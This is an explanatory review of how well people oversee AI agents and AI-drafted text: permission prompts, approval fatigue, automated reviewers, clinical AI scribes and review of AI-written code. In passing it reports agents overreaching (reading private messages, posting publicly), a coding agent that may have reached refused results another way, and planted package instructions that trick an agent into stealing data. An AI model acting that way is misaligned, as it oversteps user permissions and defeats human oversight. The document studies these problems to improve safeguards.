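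A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had stopped.

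| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Some commands probably looked less dangerous than others to both people and software. If a person checked everything the automated reviewer allowed, and did as well as these testers, the share of dangerous commands that got through would fall from 11.0% to 10.4%.

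Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue within the session may explain this decline, but it accounts for few of the misses. If testers had kept up their early rate, they would still have caught only 17% overall, instead of 13.6%. They approved most dangerous commands from the start, perhaps because they had a habit of clicking "yes" from other software, expected no harm, or wanted to get on with the coding task.

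Even the decline may not be entirely due to repetition. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If the command appeared after a fixed time, for example, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then would be the fastest clickers, who might have been less likely to catch it whenever it appeared.

The test also had no comparison group of testers who saw the command on its own and had to say whether it was safe. Without one, nobody can tell how many testers failed to read the command and how many read it without recognizing the danger. Others may have recognized it and not cared, since wiping a test environment does the tester no harm. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and might catch more. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. People would have to catch six and a half times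 as many commands to match the automated reviewer, so only a very large error would change the ranking.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the automated reviewer wrongly rejected actions in this test, and a high catch rate means little without that figure. The company was also justifying a change to its own product. The day after Anthropic's announcement, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous ones.

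### How users get rid of the prompts

Anthropic reports a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, but this excludes actions that users have already allowed by rule and so are no longer asked about. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

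Many of these rules are very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users who have given the agent almost unlimited permission could be anywhere from a quarter to a half. At some point, 62% had turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

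Anthropic sees the same pattern here as in the approval rate. But setting a broad allow-rule is a different decision from clicking reflexively. A developer who runs the agent in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it may have good reason to turn off the prompts, and settings files don't record her reason. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Whatever the reason for it, an allow-rule removes the prompts at which someone could catch the harmful actions it covers.

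Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

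This comparison is weaker evidence than the test. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have differed from the others in their work or their caution. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,600 of the auto mode sessions, including every harmful one, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe.

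Allow-rules also complicate the comparison, because the broadest ones let commands run without a prompt in manual mode, while auto mode sets them aside. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from actions that nobody was asked to approve. That would be a reason to distrust broad allow-rules, but weak evidence of how people answer prompts.

### Fewer prompts, no better decisions

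If people approve too much because they see too many prompts, showing them fewer should help. Yan's experiment tested this with 113 people, comparing the 34 who decided on all 18 actions with two other groups. Everyone supervised the same simulated day, in which 7 of the actions were overreach.

For the second group, a language model had screened the actions beforehand. It allowed 8 to run and referred the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant. People in the third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

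| | Asked about every action | Model screened first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Screening nearly halved the number of prompts, and people spent longer on each one (12 seconds on average, compared with 8). But they stopped no more overreach than the group that decided on everything. Their rate was about six points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. This is surprising given the research on rare errors, because overreach made up 70% of the screened group's prompts and only 39% of the other group's.

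One explanation is that 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, so cutting them to 10 could not reduce fatigue. The session took about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires. It can't show how screening would affect someone who would otherwise see a hundred prompts a day.

Another explanation is that many participants were happy with what Yan calls overreach. Approval varied widely from one action to the next:

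| Approved when prompted | Asked about every action | Model screened first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
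| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Without the airport call, the group that decided on everything would have had a catch rate of 68% instead of 60%. But the group's misses on the other six actions are harder to excuse, and a third of the group let the agent read their private messages even though this had nothing to do with the task.

Yan's screening model referred every doubtful action to a person, so screening alone can't raise the catch rate above what people manage on the prompts that reach them. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks actions itself. If Yan's model had blocked the ten actions it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 of the 11 actions that the tasks required, including booking a $35 ride to the airport.

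The third group, whose members wrote rules, did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the action came up. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, 31 were blocked by a "never" rule, 15 were let through by an "allow" rule and 199 led to a prompt. People approved 133 of those 199, or 67%, compared with 40% in the group that had no rules.

Selection explains part of this gap. People who had chosen "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts for it, which left the less cautious people to answer them. But selection can't explain all of the gap, because 60% of the overreach in this group went ahead even when the count includes actions that the rules settled. The groups were not fully random, since 19 of the 35 people joined in a later round that filled only this group. Among those assigned at random, though, the difference from the first group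 was slightly larger.

Yan's data can't show why people who had chosen "ask" approved so often. Perhaps choosing it felt like a precaution in itself and made them less wary when the prompt came. Participants' earlier answers suggest that a prompt is a poor way to find out what people want. Before the simulated day, they had said how an assistant should handle some typical cases. People in the third group later saw 56 prompts for kinds of action to which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered after seeing the details, or just gone along with the request.

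None of this was visible to the participants. All three groups reported a high degree of control, with no reliable difference between them.

Yan's participants stopped 60% of mild oversteps when asked about every action, while Anthropic's testers stopped 14% of clearly dangerous commands. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast fits the older research. Yan's participants had nothing else to do, read plain descriptions instead of code, and saw overreach in two of every five prompts. Anthropic's testers had a programming job to finish and saw only one bad prompt per session. A business owner who answers prompts between phone calls is closer to the testers, although her prompts may be easier to read.

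### What practitioners say about their own approvals

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests before surveying a larger group. One worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Another said that reading and approving each request "really is exhausting". A third sometimes turned the prompts off immediately, because otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The first practitioner may have become habituated or complacent, while the third deliberately turned the prompts off to save time.

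Answers in the survey depended heavily on the question. Only 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, but 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions in general.

Most practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write or delete, and 63.6% do the same for requests they didn't expect. This is a sensible way to ration attention, and it could partly excuse a high approval rate, since people who approve harmless requests with little scrutiny may still stop at the dangerous ones. But it works only if people can tell from a request that it's dangerous. About a third check which file a request names and a quarter look mainly at the command or title, and neither check would reveal much about what "python3 setup.py" does.

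It also leaves a gap in protection for read-only access. Nearly everyone in the survey (98.1%) was more willing to grant this access, but an agent that only reads can still expose a password or a private key. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of agents mishandling files, leaked secrets made up 17% of the confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Code review can't make up for this, because an agent can read a secret or delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code.

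The 61% is less alarming if the type of action is harmless, such as listing the files in a folder. It is more worrying that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, so this doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But awareness evidently doesn't make them careful enough to offset the other influences on their behavior. One of Salerno's interviewees, however, said that "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious.

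Wu and colleagues may have missed some of the least attentive developers. They discarded 251 of 583 submissions because the respondents finished too quickly. Many of these respondents were probably bots or people after the $6 payment, but some could have been developers who click through surveys the way they click through prompts.

Refusing a request doesn't guarantee that an agent won't do the same thing another way. An interviewee in Salerno's study refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, while debugging a program. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. A catch rate counts each refused request as a success, even if the agent then reaches the same result by a route that needs no approval. In 77 of the 290 reports of file damage, the rules on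 an agent's file tools didn't cover what it could do with shell commands.

Approvals are just as easy to misread. Some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past clicks which requests to approve for her. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A system trained on clicks she made when tired or rushed would keep approving similar requests automatically.

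### Prompts that careful reading cannot help

Some permission prompts give too little information for even a careful reader to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 cases, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt was uninformative, and in 80 the agent had permission to act without asking (a few cases involved both). These counts don't measure how common uninformative prompts are, because people report disasters and not the thousands of approvals that went well.

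The reports show that a prompt can make a harmless action look risky or a risky one look routine. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt displayed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. A developer who judges by appearances would hesitate over that request but approve "cargo build", the ordinary command for compiling a program written in Rust. If the program relies on a malicious component, approving the command can let a hidden script read the user's private login key.

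Automated reviewers face the same difficulty. In his comments on Anthropic's test, Willison imagines a software package that includes instructions for the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine but runs a program that steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

Users can also authorize more than they realize when they approve a prompt. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) examines prompts for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to other software. These prompts typically offer "Allow once" or "Always allow" for a whole tool. In one of the paper's examples, a user lets an agent always use a file search tool so that it can find prices in a sales folder. The agent later searches her entire home directory without another prompt, because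 it is using the same tool.

Li and colleagues built a system that offers narrower permissions, such as allowing searches only within a sales folder. In a trial, 16 participants granted these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones with ordinary prompts, and 15 of them preferred the new system. This suggests that people will accept a narrower permission when the prompt offers one. The trial was too small and too focused on preferences to show that people make fewer mistakes with the new system.

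The experiment by Hossain and colleagues comes closest to measuring how much it helps to give people better information. It tested four approval screens on 20 volunteers each. The screens ranged from a short description to the layout organized around the consequence of the action.

In the invoice example, the last screen quotes the user's restriction that the auditor may receive only summary totals. It then states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the steps that support this statement. The reader decides whether that breaks the restriction. The facts come from a separate program that records what the agent did, without using the agent's own description.

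The last two columns below give the measures from signal detection theory for each screen, calculated from its combined results with the formulas in the previous section. These measures show what the extra information changed.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests stopped | Legitimate requests rejected | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Exact details added | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
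| Instructions and full log added | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Same facts, organized by consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

People became somewhat better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, and also more willing to refuse requests in general. A design that only made them more suspicious would have increased refusals without improving their ability to tell the two apart. With 20 people per screen, the differences between neighboring rows are uncertain, but the trend from top to bottom is consistent.

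Better information removed more than half of the misses between the first screen and the last. It would probably remove a smaller share in ordinary use, because two thirds of the unsafe requests were recognizable only to someone who knew the earlier steps, and the participants had no other work to do.

Missing information is a much less likely explanation for Anthropic's result. The company considered the planted commands clearly dangerous, and the automated reviewer blocked nearly nine in ten of them. Most of the testers who approved one probably didn't read it or didn't think about what it would do. A screen that described each command's consequences might have made the danger plainer, but only to testers who were paying attention.

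Better prompts also take more time and effort. Participants rated the work as more demanding with the consequence screen than with the short description (43 versus 27 on a standard workload scale), and they took about twice as long to decide. At fifty prompts a day, they would spend 28 minutes deciding instead of 14. No one has tested whether people would still read the longer screen by the fiftieth prompt.

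The consequence screen did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with it, the same number as with the full log. The screen's accuracy also depends on the program behind it, which identified 107 of 120 violations in a separate test without people. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could lead people to trust it without checking, and they propose testing this by showing reviewers false summaries.

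Software can't reliably predict what a command such as "python3 setup.py" will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes running the command first, in a file system that holds back every change until the user accepts it. The user can then see which files the command changed, added or deleted, and can discard all the changes. The researchers tested their system with agents but did not measure whether people catch more harm this way. Holding back changes can't protect a password once an agent has read it, so the system still asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files.

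## Reviewing and signing off AI-written text and code

Reviewing a document takes more judgment than answering a permission prompt, which covers only one action. When the business owner's assistant drafts a reply to a supplier, she has to check the price, the delivery date and the promise in the last line. The screen doesn't show which of these might be wrong, and a bad draft usually reads as smoothly as a good one.

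Even a low error rate adds up over a long text. If each of *n* sentences has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one wrong sentence = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites research that found invented content in about 1.5% of nearly 13,000 sentences. At that rate, a 20-sentence note has a 26% chance of containing at least one invention. The real chance may be lower, because inventions probably cluster in difficult consultations.

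The same research found omissions at a rate of 3.5%. A reader might notice a wrong statement because it is on the screen, but to find an omission she has to work out what the text should have contained, from memory or from the source, and compare. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, gives this as the reason omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

Some wrong statements are also easier to spot than others. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned the drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, which any reader would notice. Another draft advised a heart patient to continue chemotherapy, when the patient had only described a history of cancer. That advice reads like an ordinary medical sentence, so only someone who knows what the cardiologist advised can tell that it's wrong. If the scribe had left out the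 pantoprazole altogether, the note would have looked complete.

Audits differ widely on what share of errors are omissions. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations. Omissions made up 23% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. Differences in method could explain the whole gap, since an auditor has to decide what a note should contain before calling anything missing. The share of notes with an omission is more consistent, at 15% in this audit and 18% in the one other study that counted the same way. The audit covers only the drafts, so it estimates how often they contain errors, not how often the doctors who sign them catch those errors.

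### Doctors reviewing drafted replies

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) measured missed errors directly in a simulation where primary-care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. Some drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit them before sending. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous messages on average.

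These figures imply that about 20 doctors took part, so the catch rate of roughly one third is imprecise. For any single error, the true rate could plausibly be between 15% and 55%. The figures also imply that several doctors edited a draft but left the error in. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

Doctors seem more selective in real work. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarizes trials in live medical record systems, where staff used 12% to 36% of the drafts. In one trial, staff sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Usage rates don't show how many errors reach patients, though. Doctors can't pass on errors from drafts they discard, but they probably keep the drafts that look right, and those can still contain fluent errors or omissions.

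The errors can be serious. In one simulation that Hu and colleagues include, about 7% of the replies GPT-4 drafted to invented messages from cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, so the rate may be different today.

Careful review can also use up the time the draft was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, which concluded that editing an AI reply may take longer than writing one. As in the judgement-first designs described earlier, a doctor who writes her own reply has to decide what it should contain, so she is in a better position to notice what a draft leaves out.

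### What editing shows about clinical notes

Hospitals can easily measure how much doctors edit AI-written notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 notes and left 15% of the notes untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 2% to 69%. Specialty explains some of this variation, since the median was 8% in family practice and 34% among ear, nose and throat doctors.

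*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how much they changed the everyday and medical terms in their AI-drafted notes, and only four changed almost nothing.

*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated Across Care* found no decline over time in how much doctors in a European health system edited the scribe's notes. A decline would be expected if the scribe were making them complacent. Among notes that doctors edited, the median editing time was 84.0 seconds in the first two months of use and 84.5 seconds afterwards. Between the same periods, the share of notes with no recorded edits went from 42.4% to 41.2%.

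This is some evidence against a slow loss of care, but a quick one could have gone undetected. The decline in the phone experiment took three weeks, and a similar one here would have fallen within the first two-month period. Editing time also doesn't show whether a doctor spent those 84 seconds checking a dose or shortening a paragraph.

Many edits seem to be about style. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested an AI system that interviewed simulated patients, then drafted a note and a message for a doctor to approve. The doctors often edited the notes, mainly to shorten them. Independent raters who compared the edited and unedited notes found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans. An edit therefore shows that the reviewer opened the draft, but it is weak evidence that she checked the facts.

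Human review can work much better than this. *For the record* cites a finding that review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may have caught so much because older speech recognition often produces a wrong word that makes no sense in its sentence. A language model is more likely to write a sentence that makes sense but is false. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept a machine's mistakes, but found no study that tested this directly.

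Expertise only partly protects reviewers against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. All of them could see the whole mammogram, so they did not lack information.

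### Who reviews AI-written code

Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague can read and comment on before anyone merges it into the main program. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. Output per developer roughly doubled within ten months, and review changed with it:

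| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, while the number that people commented on rose only from 39 to about 65.

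He and colleagues measured visible review, not missed errors. Their closest proxies for missed errors were the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, which declined slightly, and the frequency of bug fixes soon after an AI-written change, which was not unusually high. These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. But developers undo a change only if they notice it's faulty, and an unreviewed security hole could go unnoticed for years.

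The study also does not show that reviewers go easier on code because an AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. Volume is the more likely problem, because each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle.

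The gap seems much larger in public projects. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with and without AI in the same open-source projects. Among merged pull requests, 79% of those written with AI had no comment or review from anyone but the author or a bot, compared with 20% of those written without it. When the contributor had written none of the project's existing code, AI-assisted changes took about four hours to merge on average, while the others took nearly four days.

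This too measures visible review, and some of the gap comes from who counts as a reviewer. If a developer checks an agent's code line by line and then submits it under her own name, her review isn't counted in these figures, but if the agent submits the code itself, her comments count as outside review. More than 98% of the merged pull requests that agents submitted themselves had a human response. Gao and colleagues also suspect that people give AI the easier jobs, which need less discussion.

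Other counts show a smaller gap or none. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The human review rate was a median of 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for most of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

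### Looking longer without finding more

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to study whether people read code differently when they think an AI wrote it. They asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the code.

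Participants looked longer at labelled code, by as much as 15 seconds (60%) on a complex passage. But their eyes did not make the shorter jumps between stops that are a sign of close, line-by-line reading. Many participants still said they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly.

The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so this experiment doesn't measure missed errors either. The extra time may have been useful, because in earlier work that Khojah and colleagues cite, programmers who looked longer at faulty code found more faults.

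Each label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Seven participants used the prompt as a list of requirements and looked back and forth between it and the code. This can help reviewers find requirements that the code omits, but not those that the prompt itself leaves out.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) includes missing requirements of that kind and comes closer to measuring missed errors. In 14 coding sessions with an AI assistant, only two developers caught security problems that nobody had mentioned. One saw at once that the code for updating a user's profile never checked whose profile it was, so anyone could change anyone else's. The other asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns. The remaining twelve either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. The sample was small and the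 sessions weren't a controlled test, but they show how easily working code can be accepted without a safeguard that nobody asked for.

### "I have reviewed this"

Organizations often respond to weak review by asking reviewers to attest to their work, usually by ticking a box or signing. None of the studies of AI-written messages, notes or code described above compared reviewers with and without such a box, so they provide no evidence that it helps reviewers catch more errors.

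A box that reads "I have reviewed this" may do little, because the correct response is the same for every draft and ticking it can become a habit. The single confirming click in the hospital trial reduced wrong-patient orders somewhat, but that dialog showed who the patient was, while this box adds no information. A fair test would give half the reviewers the box, plant the same errors for everyone and compare how many each group stopped.

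The box may do more to establish responsibility. A doctor is already responsible for what she signs, as *Transforming Cardiology with AI* stresses, although *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* lists liability for AI-assisted care as an unsettled question. Ticking the attestation box makes it harder for her to claim later that nobody expected her to check the note. It can also count against her if the software's log shows that she had a ten-page draft open for four seconds, because the tick is then a record of a false declaration.

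Companies that sell or use an AI system can rely on the signature as reassurance in place of evidence. *One note in three* observes that AI scribes come with the reassurance that a clinician signs every note, and suggests that buyers ask instead for the error rate and how it was measured.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring and medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively rather than merely sign off on their output. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the system's output. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and, in some cases, to August 2028. These duties would not normally apply to a program that drafts ordinary business mail.

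Awareness of automation bias may not change much by itself. Participants in the eye-tracking experiment knew which code was supposed to come from an AI. This changed how long they looked at the code, but apparently not how closely they read it.

### Blame without control

A common objection to formal sign-off is that the reviewer takes the blame for a system she has little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A developer whose review load has doubled is one if her employer makes her responsible for every line but gives her no more time to read and no authority to delay a release.

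Defenders of named responsibility reply that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) studied this in simulated flight tasks with an imperfect automated aid. It found that automation bias was weaker in participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

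In an earlier experiment by the same group, however, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

These experiments support accountability more than checkboxes. Skitka's participants knew before they started that they would have to justify what they did, whereas an attestation box usually appears after the reviewer has finished reading, too late to affect how carefully they read. An employer could approximate the experiment by telling reviewers in advance that someone will pick a few of their approvals each month and ask them to explain what they checked. Reviewers would also need the source material and enough time to use it. Otherwise, the interviews would only document the lack of control that Elish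 describes.

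## Matching the checkpoint to stakes and frequency

A checkpoint is worth having when the harm it prevents outweighs the effort it takes. For a single action:

value of the checkpoint = *p* × *d* × *L* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, *d* is the checkpoint's catch rate, and *c* is the burden it puts on the user each time it appears. *L* and *c* must be in the same unit. Seconds of the user's time work well, because the burden of most checkpoints is the time they take.

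The table applies the formula to two requests from an AI agent. All the numbers in it are invented.

| | Edit a file with saved versions | Delete a live database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is harmful (*p*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Loss if it goes ahead (*L*) | 300 seconds | 144,000 seconds (40 hours) |
| Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | 0.3 seconds | 720 seconds |
| Checkpoint and its cost (*c*) | Yes/no prompt, 3 seconds | Typed confirmation, 30 seconds |
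| Catch rate (*d*) | 100% at best | 60% |
| Value per action | −2.7 seconds at best | +402 seconds |

The prompt before each edit takes more time than it saves, even if the user catches every harmful edit. If the agent makes 200 edits a day, the prompts take ten minutes and save at most one minute. They would save time overall only if more than one edit in 100 were harmful.

The typed confirmation is worthwhile on average, although 199 times out of 200 it only takes up half a minute of the user's time. The estimate of *p*, 1 in 200, could be 14 times too high without changing this conclusion, because at a catch rate of 60% the confirmation is worthwhile as long as at least one deletion in 2,880 is harmful.

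The formula can also compare two checkpoints for the same action. Typing the database's name takes 27 seconds longer than clicking "yes", so it is the better choice if it raises the catch rate by at least four percentage points (27 ÷ 720).

The formula omits wrongful rejections. To include them, subtract (1 − *p*) × *w* × *R*, where *w* is the wrongful rejection rate and *R* is the loss from refusing an acceptable action. *R* may be a few seconds of explaining for a file edit, but it was much larger for the patients whose urgent treatment a drug alert delayed.

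### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Weighing each outcome by its probability in this way is known as expected utility reasoning. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to an office assistant called LookOut. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the chance that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open her calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted that, or do nothing.

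Horvitz gives each outcome a score, called its utility, according to whether the user wanted the action. If *q* is the chance that she wants it, then:

expected utility of acting = *q* × (score if wanted) + (1 − *q*) × (score if unwanted)

The same calculation works for asking and for doing nothing, and the software picks the option with the highest result. With these invented scores:

| | She wants it | She doesn't want it |
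|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.6 |

the software should do nothing when *q* is below 14%, ask when it is between 14% and 83%, and act when it is higher. If an unwanted action did serious damage and scored −5 instead of 0, the software should keep asking until it was 98% sure.

An agent in the middle of a task mostly has to choose between acting and asking, and Horvitz's method gives the value formula for that choice. The chance that the action is unwanted is *p* = 1 − *q*. Asking always causes a loss *c*, but if the action is unwanted, asking prevents the loss *L* with probability *d*. Asking is therefore better when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*.

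Horvitz's scores assume that asking does some good. If the user approves everything without reading, asking has the same result as acting and also wastes her time. In the example, the scores for asking would drop to 0.9 and −0.1, which are lower than the scores for acting in both columns. The software should then never ask, but act when *q* is above 46% and otherwise do nothing.

The scores also change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the software should be surer before it acts. When she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the software should act sooner.

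LookOut had two other features that suit today's agents. If it asked the user a question and got no answer, it withdrew without acting. If it couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar to the whole week instead of guessing. An assistant that is unsure whether to send a reply can save it as a draft. Horvitz does not report testing whether the thresholds made users better off, and opening a calendar by mistake does little harm, so LookOut shows how the method works but not how well it would handle dangerous actions.

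### Prompts compete for attention

The catch rate at one checkpoint can depend on how many others the user has seen. Suppose the agent asks about all 200 edits, and the user has stopped reading by the time it asks to delete the database. If her catch rate for the deletion drops from 60% to 15%, the typed confirmation gains 78 seconds instead of 402. The edit prompts have therefore lost her another 324 seconds at the deletion checkpoint.

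Böhme and Grossklags (2011) argue in *The security cost of cheap user interaction* that every false alarm or needless prompt uses up attention that other warnings may need. They describe this as a negative externality, a harm to people outside a decision, such as smoke from a factory. A company that adds a prompt gets a record of consent, but much of the lost attention is a problem for other companies' programs, so each company has reason to ask too often. One remedy they discuss is a tax on the use of attention, like a tax on pollution.

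If the agent in the example deletes one database a week and asks for approval of 1,000 edits, the 324 seconds come to a tax of about a third of a second per edit prompt, which is small next to the 3 seconds the prompt already takes. If losing the database were 100 times as harmful, each edit prompt would do 32 seconds of damage elsewhere, and the tax would matter far more than the time spent on the prompt itself.

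The size of this effect is uncertain, and the drop from 60% to 15% is only a guess. Over three weeks, the students in the phone experiment became much worse at refusing risky apps. But hospital confirmations kept most of their effect for two years, and Yan found that nearly halving the number of prompts did not raise the catch rate.

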